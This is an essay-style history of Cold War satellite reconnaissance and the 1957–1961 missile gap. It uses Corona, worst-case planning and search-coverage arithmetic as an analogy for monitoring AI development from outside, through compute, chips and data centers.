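# Cold War satellite reconnaissance and the search for an equivalent in AI

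## Worst-case planning and what observation can change

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union used satellite reconnaissance, chiefly photography from orbit, to count each other's missiles, bombers and submarines. Its best-known result came in 1961, when American photographs showed far fewer Soviet long-range missiles than US planners had feared. Some Americans now fear that China is ahead in artificial intelligence, or soon will be, and researchers have looked for ways to watch AI development from outside, such as counting data centers from orbit, tracking chips and monitoring the largest computations. How much this could achieve depends on how governments plan when they don't know what their rivals have.

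### Why planners prepare for the most a rival might have

A planner who cannot see a rival's forces still has to decide how many weapons to buy. Buying too many wastes money, while buying too few may lose a war or invite one. If the second error looks much worse than the first, it makes sense to plan for the most the rival might have rather than what it probably has, an approach known as worst-case planning. Robert McNamara, US secretary of defense for most of the 1960s, defended it publicly in his "Mutual Deterrence" speech (1967), saying that security depends on "assuming a worst plausible case" and being able to cope with it. He had been blunter in private. Michael Krepon, in *Action, Reaction* (2014), quotes a December 1962 conversation in which McNamara advised President Kennedy to take the estimated requirement for strategic forces and "double it and buy it".

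Because weapons take years to build, a planner has to guess at the rival's future forces as well as its present ones. In 1966, the *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* on strategic forces estimated that the Soviet Union had 310 to 364 intercontinental missile launchers that year and would have 600 to 695 in 1968 and 660 to 1,000 in 1971. The gap between the low and high estimates grows from 54 to 340 in five years, even though the United States already had several years of satellite photographs. Photographs constrain estimates of what a rival has today much more than estimates of what it will have decided to build by the time one's own weapons are ready.

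McNamara tested American forces against an "expected" threat and then against several "higher-than-expected" ones. One of these was a very extensive Soviet defense against ballistic missiles, which would have cost Moscow the equivalent of $25 billion over five years. He did not predict that the Soviets would build it, but he wrote that the United States could not be sure they wouldn't. He recommended new Poseidon missiles for 31 submarines, along with devices to help the land-based Minuteman missiles penetrate defenses. The worst case he thought worth hedging against combined this defense with accurate multiple warheads on the large Soviet SS-9 missile, and he called it "unlikely, but possible". He considered more extreme threats too improbable to justify further action. So worst-case planning, at least in this version, has a cutoff based on a judgment about probability, which evidence can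 change.

### How two such planners drive each other on

The rival also plans for the worst case. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account of what follows in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Leaders who do not understand this believe they have threatened nobody, so they take the other side's alarm as proof of hostility and try to "play it safe" by arming further. Two states can end up in an arms race this way even if both want only to keep what they have.

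McNamara's calculations show how the same Soviet missile force could worry Washington and still look too small to a planner in Moscow. He included the SS-9s with multiple warheads in his worst case. But he also judged them "with extreme conservatism, as a Soviet planner might do", by asking what would be left after an American first strike. On that assumption, the SS-9s, the submarine missiles and the older Soviet rockets would together kill less than 10% of the US population.

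McNamara worked through the next step in a second draft memorandum to Johnson, written late in 1966, on whether to deploy an American missile defense called Nike-X. He estimated that without the defense, an all-out Soviet first strike in 1976 would kill about 100 million Americans. Defending 25 cities, for roughly $10 billion, would cut this to 15 million if the Soviets did nothing in response, an assumption he thought very unrealistic. If they added 200 mobile missiles, the figure would rise back to 90 million. Both countries would have spent heavily and remained nearly as exposed as before. McNamara noted that the United States was itself already spending more on its offensive forces because of the defenses the Soviets seemed to be building.

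Some strategists thought this picture too mechanical. Krepon records that Albert Wohlstetter, a leading theorist of deterrence, dismissed the action-reaction idea as a "portentous tautology", and that Harold Brown, a later defense secretary, observed that the Soviets built up both when the United States did and when it slowed down. If Brown was right, better information in Washington would have done little to restrain Moscow. It could still have saved the United States from buying weapons against forces that did not exist, a more modest benefit that does not depend on any theory of Soviet behavior. McNamara himself came to think that few of the people who built up the arsenals would have chosen the overall result. In *Blundering into Disaster* (1987), he wrote that each decision he had taken part in, considered by itself, "appeared rational or inescapable".

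### What a better estimate changes

If ignorance raises the worst-case estimate, information should lower it, and can lower it by much more than it lowers the best guess. In an invented example, a planner's best guess is that a rival has 60 launchers, but the evidence is thin and she cannot rule out 200. New photographs cut the best guess to 20 and the upper bound to 25. The best guess falls by a factor of three, while a force sized to the upper bound, with one weapon for each enemy launcher, shrinks by a factor of eight, from 200 weapons to 25.

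Only part of that fall comes from the lower best guess. If the photographs had lowered the best guess to 20 but left the planner as unsure as before, with an upper bound still 3.3 times the guess, she would have needed about 67 weapons. The rest of the fall, from 67 to 25, comes from her greater certainty. Observation can therefore be very valuable even when it confirms what everyone already thought. Photographs that left the best guess at 60 but lowered the upper bound to 75 would still remove 125 weapons from the plan.

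The same invented numbers give a rough idea of what happens when both sides plan this way. Suppose each side builds to match its upper bound for the other's force, and that bound is always 3.3 times the true number. If one side has 60 launchers, the other builds 200, and the first then builds up to 667. If the upper bound is only 1.25 times the true number, 20 launchers on one side lead to 25 on the other, and then to about 31 on the first. Real governments did not match each other launcher for launcher, and budgets would end the first sequence early, but greater uncertainty still makes the buildup faster. George Rathjens, an MIT scientist who had served on defense panels, reasoned in roughly this way. Krepon quotes him as calling reduced uncertainty about a rival's intentions and capabilities a "sine qua non" for curtailing the arms race.

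Intentions are harder to establish. Jervis thought inspection could ease the security dilemma by relieving immediate worries and giving warning of danger, but even perfect inspection could not guarantee that a state would stay peaceful. He argued that inspection helps when each side is ready to hold back if the other does. If a state would rather be ahead than level, learning that its rival is weak may encourage it to press on. Jervis also considered how much loss a state could withstand if it waited. American opponents of a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb believed the country would be safe even if the Soviets got ahead, while the program's advocates expected near-certain catastrophe. A government that expects catastrophe if it falls behind in a technology will want a very low upper bound on its rival's capabilities before it relaxes.

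### When finding nothing is informative

The upper bound usually depends on things nobody has seen, such as missiles that might be in an unphotographed forest. To lower it, an observer has to learn something from a search that finds nothing. How much the observer learns depends on search coverage, the probability that the search would have found the object if it existed.

Let p be the probability, before the search, that a hidden force exists, and let c be the coverage. Two possibilities remain after a search that finds nothing. Either the force exists and the search missed it, which had probability p(1 − c), or there is no force, which had probability 1 − p. The probability that the force exists is now the first as a share of both:

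p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + 1 − p)

If a planner starts at even odds, p = 0.5, an empty search with coverage of 0.9 lowers the probability of a hidden force to about 9%. With coverage of 0.3, it falls only to about 41%. The result also depends on her starting suspicion. Someone who was 90% sure of a hidden force will still put it at 47% after an empty search with coverage of 0.9, so two honest analysts can disagree about the same blank photographs. A planner who prepares for anything more likely than one in twenty would need coverage of about 0.95 to stand down, even if she started at p = 0.5.

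Repeating a search helps only if the new search could find what the old one missed. More passes by the same satellite, for example, will not reveal a force hidden in a tunnel. Three independent searches, each with coverage of 0.3, have a combined coverage of about 0.66, so finding nothing in all three lowers the probability of a hidden force from 50% to about 26%.

Coverage also varies with a program's stage. In 1966 McNamara reported no evidence of Soviet work on multiple independently aimed warheads, but said the United States might not see such a program until about three years before the weapons were deployed in significant numbers. The United States could observe flight tests but almost no laboratory work. The absence of tests was therefore good evidence that the weapons would not be deployed in significant numbers within two or three years, but poor evidence about later deployment.

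### What there is to see in AI

The leading AI models are produced by training runs, long computations in which a program adjusts a model's internal numbers to fit very large amounts of data. Thousands of specialized chips do the arithmetic together in a data center, a building that supplies them with power, cooling and fast connections. Compute is the computing capacity used to train and run AI systems. The size of a training run is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, that it performs. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) put the training of that year's most powerful systems at about 10^25 FLOP. Because chips differ, analysts often express a stock of them in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the output of one Nvidia H100 chip. The usual measure of a data center is IT power capacity, the electrical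 power available to the computers, excluding cooling and other overhead.

Compute is easier to observe from outside than the other inputs to a model, which are data and algorithms that can be as easy to move as an email attachment. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives five reasons. Frontier developers cannot do without compute, and the amount they use in training had doubled about every six months for a decade. Large clusters are physically conspicuous. Chips, unlike algorithms, are objects that a government can withhold. Their number and performance can be measured. Few companies are involved, and one of them, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. Wasil and colleagues add that a reasonably accurate figure for the energy reaching a site should allow a rough estimate of the computation done there, though perhaps one good enough only to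 catch large violations of an agreement. A state could attempt much of this with national technical means, the satellites and other sensors it uses to watch another state without entering its territory or asking its consent.

### Six questions about any attempt to observe a rival

Whether observation can bring a worst case down, for missiles or for AI, turns on the answers to six questions.

1. Is the feared thing countable? A launcher is a single object, and a fear of 200 launchers is a fear about a number. A fear that a rival is "ahead in AI" may be about its stock of chips, which someone could count, or about an idea in a researcher's head.

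2. Is it hard to hide? The answer sets the search coverage, and the rival has a say in it. Wasil and colleagues list ways to conceal a data center: put it underground, pump its heat into a large body of water, or place it inside a power plant where its consumption will not stand out.

3. Is it slow enough to build that observers see it in time? The same authors want warning that is "early and reliable", early meaning before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage. McNamara expected perhaps two years between the first detectable tests of multiple warheads on the SS-9 and their entry into service. A training run can be over in months.

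4. Does the count track capability? By late 1966 American intelligence had identified at least 22 complexes of a new Soviet defensive system, and analysts still disagreed about whether it was meant to shoot down bombers or missiles. AI has a similar difficulty. Tamper-detecting meters could report how much energy chips use and how they communicate, but, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board points out, could not attest to what is being computed.

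5. Do decision-makers receive and believe the result? Secrecy can keep a good estimate from the people who need it, and a government that already sees a rival as an enemy will discount reassuring news. There is also a style of planning that evidence hardly touches. The Project on Defense Alternatives described American "uncertainty hawks" of the years after the Cold War, for whom any danger that seemed remotely possible deserved attention. Such planners have given up the cutoff that McNamara kept, and with it the point at which an empty search could change their minds.

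6. Is what observers see smaller than what planners feared? Nothing guarantees it. In November 1965 the National Intelligence Estimate, the US intelligence agencies' joint written judgment, forecast 200 to 250 Soviet SS-11 missiles in operation by mid-1968; a year later the forecast for the same date was 320 to 400. Richard Whalen, in a Fortune article reprinted in the Congressional Record under the heading *Systems of Nuclear Defense* (1967), contrasted the false alarms of earlier years, which had rested on projections of what the Soviets could build, with confirmed deployments that were now pushing estimates up. Even so, the new missiles did not outrun American plans. The Soviet build-up had passed the previous year's forecast, McNamara told Johnson, but not the "higher than expected" case on which the United States had based its program.

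## The missile gap and the satellites that ended it, 1957 to 1961

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested a missile of intercontinental range, and on 4 October it put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. On 12 November the US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles ready by the end of 1962, or a year sooner with a crash program. The United States then planned to have 24 Atlas missiles by 1960 and 65 by 1961. This was the start of the missile gap, the mistaken belief that the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental missiles or soon would be. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* reprints two accounts of how this belief grew and collapsed: a formerly secret history by Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter of the CIA, and a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan, who is more critical of the agencies.

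### From factory floors to deployed missiles

Kaplan traces the figure of 500 to an earlier scare about bombers. In the mid-1950s Air Force analysts estimated how many long-range Bison bombers a Moscow factory could build from its floor area, which they took from captured German reconnaissance photographs. They assumed that the plant ran two shifts, that it would grow more efficient at a known rate and that a second plant would follow, and they arrived at about 500 bombers by the early 1960s. American targeting studies suggested that the Soviets would need about that many, so the two calculations seemed to support each other. CIA economists then noticed that the tail numbers of photographed planes ended only in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, which implied that the factory built them in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed. The bomber estimate collapsed in 1957, just as Sputnik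 went up, and in Kaplan's account Air Force intelligence then applied the same figure of 500 to missiles.

By 1958 American U-2 spy planes had photographed enough of the Soviet missile industry for analysts to measure factory floor space again. In February 1960 the intelligence agencies approved NIE 11-8-59, which projected 35 Soviet missiles on launchers in mid-1960 and 140 to 200 in mid-1961. Parkinson and Potter report that the low projections matched the output of one plant and the high ones the output of two. They also report that the Soviets actually had four launchers on both dates, a count analysts established later from the whole course of the Soviet program. The projection for mid-1961 was therefore 35 to 50 times the actual number.

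CIA's June 1961 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack*, calculated how many missiles one large Soviet factory could have supplied. After an 18-month run-up, such a plant could build 10 to 15 missiles a month. If it had started in early 1959, it would have made 200 to 300 by mid-1961, leaving 125 to 200 for the armed forces after tests, space launches and other uses. Each step is reasonable, but the calculation doesn't account for whether the Soviets wanted to use a factory that way or had anywhere to put the missiles. The agencies had narrowed the candidates for the factory to a few but could not identify it. By then they had concluded that deployment was limited by launch sites, which took longer to build than missiles.

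The American intelligence agencies lacked other evidence of Soviet intentions, so they relied on statements by Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organized mass production of intercontinental missiles. Edward Proctor and Roland Inlow, the CIA's leading missile analysts, studied Moscow's claims and by June accepted this one as fact. Two years later the agencies were still using Khrushchev's remarks, and took two of them as signs that he wanted several hundred launchers. He had told allied officials that 300 missiles would be enough to destroy the United States, and had told Western visitors that he had looked into what a missile force would cost.

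Soviet flight tests did not fit the American estimate of when the Soviets would have 500 intercontinental missiles. American radar and other sensors could follow the tests, and by August 1958 the Soviets had fired only six missiles to intercontinental range. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at the company that made the Atlas missile, knew from experience that a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was ready. He told Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, that the CIA must be missing most of the Soviet tests. Dulles's staff looked for the missing tests, found none, and gradually concluded that the estimate was wrong. A panel of outside experts under Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft had expected 30 to 40 Soviet tests by July 1959. When it met that August, there had been 25, and it judged the program "deliberate" rather than a crash effort. The intelligence agencies accepted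 this and moved back the date by which they expected the 500-missile force. But they still assumed that the Soviets would deploy large numbers of the missile being tested, which they called the SS-6.

### How the numbers followed the budgets

The agencies could not agree on a single projection in their next estimate, in August 1960. For mid-1961 the CIA expected 150 Soviet missiles on launchers, the Air Force 200, and the Army and Navy 50, according to the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). For mid-1963 the figures were 400, 700 and 200. The Air Force operated America's bombers and land-based missiles, and a large Soviet force was its best argument for buying more of them. The Army and Navy competed with it for the same money. The estimate carried 36 dissenting footnotes, which in Parkinson and Potter's view served the short-term interests of the services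 that wrote them. Intelligence officers at the Strategic Air Command, the part of the Air Force that would have fought a nuclear war, went further. One of them, George Keegan, gave briefings on Soviet missiles that he said were hidden in barns and medieval monasteries.

These interests explain the spread of the estimates better than they explain the error. The Army and Navy's estimate of 50 suited them as well as 200 suited the Air Force, yet it was still about 12 times too high. According to Parkinson and Potter, the February 1960 projections were wrong mainly because nobody in Washington knew that the Soviets had decided to build very few SS-6 launchers. The continuing tests, the strongest evidence available, suggested otherwise, so an analyst with no budget to defend could have made the same mistake.

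### What the U-2 had not covered

Photographs of the launch sites would have settled the matter, but the U-2 had covered little of the Soviet Union. It had flown over the country since 1956 and had photographed the missile test range at Tyuratam, in Kazakhstan, in August 1957. But Soviet radar tracked it from the first overflight, and the Soviet government protested. President Eisenhower, who hoped for arms control talks, allowed few flights and stopped them for 16 months at the height of the missile gap controversy. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down Francis Gary Powers, whose targets included suspected launch complexes at Plesetsk and Yur'ya in the north, and the overflights ended.

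That July, CIA analysts measured how much of the Soviet Union the U-2 had photographed since January 1959. In a study that the CIA (1995) later declassified and published, they found that it had covered 7.5% of the country, 13.6% of the land suitable for long-range missiles and about 11.5% of the railway mileage. In the eight regions where the analysts most expected to find missiles, it had photographed only 3.6% of the land. They estimated that travelers looking out of trains, cars and aircraft had seen less than 1% of the country.

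If a planner thought there was a 50% chance that one launch complex was hidden somewhere on the suitable land, the search coverage formula would lower that chance only to about 46% after a search of 13.6% of the land found nothing. The Air Force could therefore reasonably answer every report of photographs showing no launch complex by pointing to the land not yet searched.

### How Corona worked

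Corona, a satellite program run jointly by the CIA and the Air Force, was meant to fill in that map. Kenneth Greer described how it worked in a secret 1973 history. A Thor rocket launched from California put the satellite into an orbit that passed close to both poles, so that different parts of the Soviet Union came beneath it as the Earth turned. The camera scanned from side to side across the line of flight and photographed the ground in successive strips. The designers chose to return the film itself to Earth because they expected pictures sent by radio to be poor.

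On the early flights, the exposed film wound into a capsule that came down after 17 orbits, seven of them over closed territory. The satellite tilted downward by 60 degrees and released the capsule. Gas jets spun the capsule to keep it steady, and a small rocket slowed it until it fell out of orbit. A parachute opened high above the Pacific near Hawaii, where an Air Force plane trailing a hook tried to catch the capsule in the air. A one-second error in the release moved the landing point by about five miles.

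Between February 1959 and June 1960 the Corona satellite program attempted 12 launches and recovered nothing. The first film came back on 19 August 1960, less than four months after the Soviet Union shot down Francis Gary Powers's U-2. The 20-pound roll covered at least a million square miles of the Soviet Union and eastern Europe, more than all the U-2 flights over the Soviet Union combined. Interpreters found 64 airfields and 26 previously unknown anti-aircraft missile sites on it. Failures continued, and by early August 1961 only four of 17 missions with cameras had produced usable photographs. Those four covered nearly half of the area of interest.

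Corona's pictures were much coarser than the U-2's. Ground resolution is the size on the ground of the smallest detail, including the space around it, that a photograph can show. The first Corona camera had a nominal resolution of 40 feet, though interpreters judged that the August 1960 film achieved 20 to 30. At that scale an analyst could pick out a runway or a railway spur but could hardly identify a missile. Only part of the ground on the first film was free of cloud, so the interpreters marked every target in their index as clear, overcast or something in between. Because clouds move, a later mission might photograph what an earlier one had missed.

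### What an empty photograph could rule out

Coarse pictures were good enough because the SS-6 was so awkward to deploy. The missile weighed 450,000 to 500,000 pounds, about twice as much as an Atlas, and only a railway could carry it any distance. Its liquid propellants could not stay in its tanks for long, so each missile needed on-site storage for at least five large rail tank cars of propellant. It also needed buildings for assembly and checking, heavy lifting gear and ground-based radio guidance equipment. In June 1961 the CIA and the other agencies estimated that launchers would stand in pairs several miles apart, with two or three pairs to a complex, and that a complex might cover many square miles.

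Analysts therefore had to search only the land near railways, looking for a large site with a fairly predictable layout. They also knew that a launch complex took 18 to 24 months to build. If a clear photograph taken in July 1961 showed only forest beside a stretch of railway, no launcher was likely to be working there before 1963.

Wide photographic coverage could rule out a missile gap well before it could rule out a handful of missiles, as a rough calculation shows. If analysts have clear photographs of a fraction f of the suitable land, and n complexes are scattered over that land at random, the chance of missing all of them is (1 − f)^n. The agencies thought that 50 to 100 launchers would mean 10 to 15 complexes. With the U-2's coverage of 0.136, the chance of missing all ten complexes would be 23%. With coverage of 0.3, which allows generously for cloud over the half of the land that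 Corona had photographed by August 1961, that chance would be less than 3%, but the chance of missing a single complex would still be 70%.

The Soviets did not place their sites at random, and the calculation fails if interpreters cannot recognize a missile complex in a photograph. This was a problem before 1961, because nobody had a picture of a confirmed operational site for comparison. The calculation would also fail if the Soviets had hidden missiles in monasteries, as Keegan imagined. But a new rail spur, a propellant store and several hundred construction workers outside a monastery would have looked unusual, and the Soviets would have had to build many such sites.

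### June and September 1961

When the agencies approved their estimate of 7 June 1961, they had film from two successful Corona missions. They had examined about 100 suspected areas and rejected most, leaving about a dozen that they could neither confirm nor dismiss. They thought they had found so little either because their coverage was poor and Soviet security good, or because the Soviets had not deployed much. Most of the agencies estimated 50 to 100 launchers, but three groups dissented. The table compares their figures with those of the year before.

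| Estimate of Soviet launchers in mid-1961 | CIA or majority | Army and Navy | Air Force | State Department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made in February 1960 | 140–200 | low end of the range | 185 | high end of the range |
| Made in August 1960 | 150 | 50 | 200 | between the CIA and the Air Force |
| Made in June 1961 | 50–100 | "a few" | at least 120 | 75–125 |
| Later count | 4 | | | |

The dissenters disagreed mainly about how to treat an absence of evidence. The Army and Navy argued that building launchers for such a cumbersome missile would have been a major undertaking, which the United States would have detected, so the "near absence of evidence" supported their low figure. The Air Force replied that nobody could expect to see more than a small part of the program with such partial coverage. It claimed reasonably good evidence of deployment in six areas and was considering about 20 more.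 If some of these turned out to be mistakes, it wrote, "undoubtedly others will be identified to replace them", so by its reasoning ruling out any particular site would not lower the total.

The State Department's objection was closer to worst-case planning. Roger Hilsman, its intelligence chief, had no weapons program to promote. He argued that where evidence was thin, an honest estimate had to give the largest force the Soviets could have as well as the probable one, because policymakers had to take the possible force into account. He put the largest possible force at 200 launchers but thought 100 much more likely.

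Two more Corona missions returned film in June and July. Interpreters found two launch complexes on it, including one at Yur'ya, where Powers had been heading. Both belonged to a later Soviet program for a smaller missile, the SS-7. Other suspected sites turned out either to be something else or to be in an early stage of construction. Finding real complexes lowered the estimate because it showed that the camera could detect them, so photographs of other places that showed no complexes became stronger evidence that none were there.

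The Hyland panel met again in early September and concluded that the Soviets had no more than 25 working launch pads, or perhaps 50 counting those under construction. In NIE 11-8/1-61, issued on 21 September, the agencies estimated that the Soviets had 10 to 25 launchers able to fire at the United States, and they expected no marked increase in the following months. The top of the majority's range had fallen from 200 to 25 in a year and a half, and from 100 to 25 in the last 15 weeks. The Air Force dissented again, predicting a faster build-up than the other agencies did.

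The difference mattered because a force of 10 to 25 launchers could destroy cities but could not disarm the United States. In June the agencies had calculated that the Soviets would need about 50 launchers to hit each of the 25 largest American metropolitan areas. With 100 they would have a fair chance of severely damaging the bomber bases, and with 200 of damaging the less protected missile sites as well. The *National Intelligence Estimate*, as published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, describes the smaller force as a grave threat to some urban areas but a limited one to American nuclear forces. Bombers and submarine missiles still made up most of the Soviet capacity to attack the United States.

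### Ten to 25 launchers, or four missiles

Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war planning at the RAND Corporation in those years, later said the Soviet Union had four missiles. This agrees with the retrospective count of four launchers in mid-1961. It is also compatible with the September estimate, which recorded what the agencies could not rule out at the time, with large areas still unphotographed and new complexes under construction. The retrospective count rises to 38 launchers by mid-1962, so the sites that worried the agencies in 1961 were real but unfinished.

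Some of the difference may come from whether people counted missiles or launchers, and whether they included the test range at Tyuratam, which the agencies had noted in June could be used to fire missiles in a war. Still, if four is right, the low end of the September range was two and a half times the true number, and the high end was about six times. The photographs ended the missile gap without giving the exact number, and an error of 21 launchers was tolerable for a planner who had feared 200.

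### Penkovsky and the analysts who had found almost nothing

Human intelligence contributed to the change along with photography. In April 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, began meeting British and American officers. A CIA report of 16 May quoted him as calling the missile gap a hoax. Penkovsky said Khrushchev wanted the world to think he had a great missile force, but that it practically did not exist. He added that it would exist in time, because the whole Soviet economy was working toward it. A footnote to the June estimate gives much the same account and attributes it to senior Soviet officers and a clandestine source with a reliable record.

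The majority had Penkovsky's report and still estimated 50 to 100 launchers, so it was clearly not decisive by itself. He was passing on what generals had told him and gave no list of sites that anyone could check. But he did offer an explanation for why there had been many tests and no deployment, which had puzzled analysts for two years. Parkinson and Potter say that his testimony tentatively supported the case for a small program. Another clue came from the explosion of the first SS-7 on its launch pad in October 1960, which killed many people, probably including the commander of the Soviet missile forces. As analysts pieced together what had happened, they realized that the Soviets already had a successor to the SS-6 and so had less reason to build many sites for the older missile. Bird and Bird credit both Penkovsky and the satellites with the final answer, but the timing favors the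 satellites, since the large revision followed the summer's film rather than his report.

Analysts had come close to the answer much earlier. In April 1960 a working group from the intelligence agencies finished reviewing about 95 suspected launch sites. It confirmed only the test range at Tyuratam, rated four others possible and rated none probable. Inlow had meanwhile estimated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles would require as many as 500,000 construction workers and numerous factories. Analysts might have missed a particular site because U-2 coverage was limited, but that could not explain why they had found no trace of an effort that size.

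Plesetsk, one of the four possible sites, did become an operational SS-6 base, though the agencies did not firmly identify it as one until 1962. In June 1961 the majority still counted another of the four, Polyarnyy Ural, as an operational base, although the Soviets had abandoned construction there in 1959. The skeptics' reasoning was sound and their figure of "a few" launchers was almost exactly right, but they could not prove it to colleagues who had different assumptions about Soviet aims. Corona's most important contribution was to give both sides evidence that did not depend on those assumptions.

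### Why the public argument went on

Eisenhower had doubted the gap since 1958. That year he asked an aide, Andrew Goodpaster, to find out what had become of the bomber gap, and learned how much of that estimate had rested on a second factory that was never built. He could not explain his confidence in public, because much of it came from the U-2, whose existence he was keeping from Congress. Senator Stuart Symington, a former secretary of the Air Force who hoped to be president, got his figures from Air Force contacts. According to Kaplan, he and other Democrats did not know that the agencies disagreed with one another. When officials told them there would be no gap, they concluded that the officials were fools or liars.

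Secrecy misled experts as well. After 1958 the CIA stopped sending its annual estimates to contractors, including RAND, where much of the country's thinking about nuclear war took place. The last estimate RAND saw was the most alarming of the series, and from then on its analysts got their figures from the Air Force. When Albert Wohlstetter and his colleagues tested their conclusions against a smaller Soviet force, they tried 150 or 250 missiles and thought they were being cautious, unaware that some agencies expected only 50.

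In January 1960 Thomas Gates, the secretary of defense, told a congressional committee that there was no missile gap. He explained that the intelligence agencies now estimated what the Soviets intended to build instead of what they could build. To his critics, this sounded like changing the measure to get a more comfortable answer. A week later, senators questioned Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, in closed session. He insisted that the new figures came from better evidence and said that about 20% of the Soviet test missiles had failed after launch. When Senator Stuart Symington asked whether the CIA knew how many had failed before launch, Dulles answered that its sources on failures were highly sensitive and that it got too little intelligence about failures before launch.

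Satellite reconnaissance brought tighter secrecy. A week after the first film came back, Eisenhower ordered that only people on an approved list could see the photographs or know they existed. The government told the public that the launches were part of a research program called Discoverer, and had sent up four black mice to support this cover story. The United States did not admit using satellites for intelligence until 1978.

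Releasing the intelligence during the 1960 election could have shown voters how weak the evidence was and how widely the estimates differed, but it would not have ended the argument. The first satellite film gave no direct evidence about the deployment of intercontinental missiles, and most of the agencies still expected the Soviets to have well over 100 by the following summer. On 25 September 1961, four days after a new estimate was ready, the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had been one of the loudest voices warning of a gap, reported that the estimated maximum had dropped from about 200 Soviet missiles to well under 50. John F. Kennedy, who had backed the Air Force's warnings as a senator, was by then president. In the spring of 1963 he was still asking his national security adviser for a study of how the mistake had happened.

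## What each side did once Soviet missiles had been counted

After the intelligence agencies cut their estimate to 10 to 25 Soviet launchers in September 1961, the Kennedy administration had to decide whether to tell Moscow what it knew. On 21 October Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, spoke to the Business Council, an association of company heads, in Hot Springs, Virginia. *Address by Roswell L. Gilpatric, Deputy Secretary of Defense* (1961) gives numbers for American forces, including 600 heavy bombers, but none for Soviet missiles. In excerpts printed by Time magazine, he claimed that even after a surprise attack the United States could hit back with a force "at least as extensive as what the Soviets can deliver by striking first". He did not mention satellites. According to Realtime1960s, a website that reposts news of the period, the closest he came to explaining how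 Washington knew was to say that the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Americans had to take the Kremlin's boasts at face value.

Gilpatric said in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986* that Kennedy read the speech in advance, national security adviser McGeorge Bundy wrote parts of it, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk made changes. They meant it for both Khrushchev, who was threatening Western access to Berlin, and the NATO allies, whom Washington wanted to spend more on conventional forces. In another part of the interview, published by the Boston broadcaster WGBH, Gilpatric recalled concluding by February or March 1961 that the missile gap was in America's favor. After the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba that April, the administration wanted to show Khrushchev that it did not feel weak.

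In the same speech, Gilpatric announced that the United States had sped up its missile submarine program and expanded its capacity to produce Minuteman missiles. Soviet leaders therefore learned on the same day that the United States knew it was ahead and that it intended to keep building.

### Why the United States went on to 1,000 Minutemen

The Minuteman was a solid-fueled intercontinental missile that could wait in an underground silo and launch at short notice. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VIII*, Eisenhower had left office with a goal of 540 Minutemen by mid-1964 and 19 submarines carrying Polaris missiles. In September 1961, just as the threat collapsed, McNamara recommended 1,000 Minutemen by mid-1967, including 100 on railway cars, and 41 submarines, more than twice Eisenhower's number. His Minuteman goal was nearly double Eisenhower's, but it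 extended three years further. He wanted 600 Minutemen by mid-1964, only 60 more than Eisenhower, and the other 400 over the next three years.

In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, McNamara explained that he wanted the missiles for a force that could survive a Soviet attack, strike back at bomber bases and missile sites, and still hold enough in reserve to destroy Soviet cities. A military study had given him a list of 1,350 to 2,200 targets for 1967, including 400 to 1,100 hardened silos, although nobody had seen any sign that the Soviets were building them. Counting the existing launchers therefore did little to shrink the list. McNamara put the current Soviet force at 25 to 50 launchers and expected 200 to 400 missiles by mid-1964, while the Air Force's most pessimistic figure was about 850.

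He then calculated what his force and the larger one the military services proposed would each destroy in 1967, after a well-executed Soviet surprise attack. The pessimistic case was meant to show what would happen if everything went badly.

| | McNamara's force | The services' force |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based and submarine missiles | 1,887 | 3,569 |
| Urban industry destroyed, median case | 79% | 79% |
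| Urban industry destroyed, pessimistic case | 68% | 68% |
| Hardened silos destroyed, median case | 7% | 25% |
| Hardened silos destroyed, pessimistic case | 1% | 5% |

The services' program would have cost about $10 billion more over five years without measurably increasing the damage to Soviet cities. It would have destroyed more silos, but still left three-quarters of them standing in the median case. McNamara also refused to aim for a force that could disarm the Soviet Union in a first strike. He thought this was almost certainly impossible, partly because the United States could not find missile submarines at sea, and that trying would likely provoke an arms race.

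He still had to consider that the Soviets might build more than anyone expected, but he argued that the United States would find out in time. He was expanding Minuteman production capacity to over 60 missiles a month, and a new silo-based missile would take about 26 months from order to deployment. With reliable observation, he could keep the option of a larger force without buying it in advance. This is probably the clearest case of reconnaissance restraining an American program.

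The pressure to buy more missiles came mainly from the Air Force, which wanted 2,300 Minutemen in silos and 300 mobile ones by 1967. General Curtis LeMay, its chief of staff, called the reductions unjustified in *Memorandum from Gen. LeMay to SAFS, September 18* (1961). Gilpatric remembered months of argument before the administration settled on 1,000. When Arthur Goldberg, the secretary of labor, went to the missile sites to resolve strikes, Air Force officers persuaded him to tell the president that McNamara was wrong.

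Most of Kennedy's civilian advisers thought 1,000 missiles were too many. In *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13*, Taylor reported that most of those who had reviewed the program believed it went beyond what purely military arguments could justify, "particularly when the more recent intelligence estimates are taken into account". They asked whether 29 submarines threatening 150 cities might deter the Soviets just as well as 41 threatening 200. They also asked whether the program might push Moscow into a build-up it would otherwise avoid, and admitted that they could not answer with confidence. They worried, too, that the public had come to believe security required ever more missiles. The planned number did not change, although the advisers had seen the new estimate and understood what it implied.

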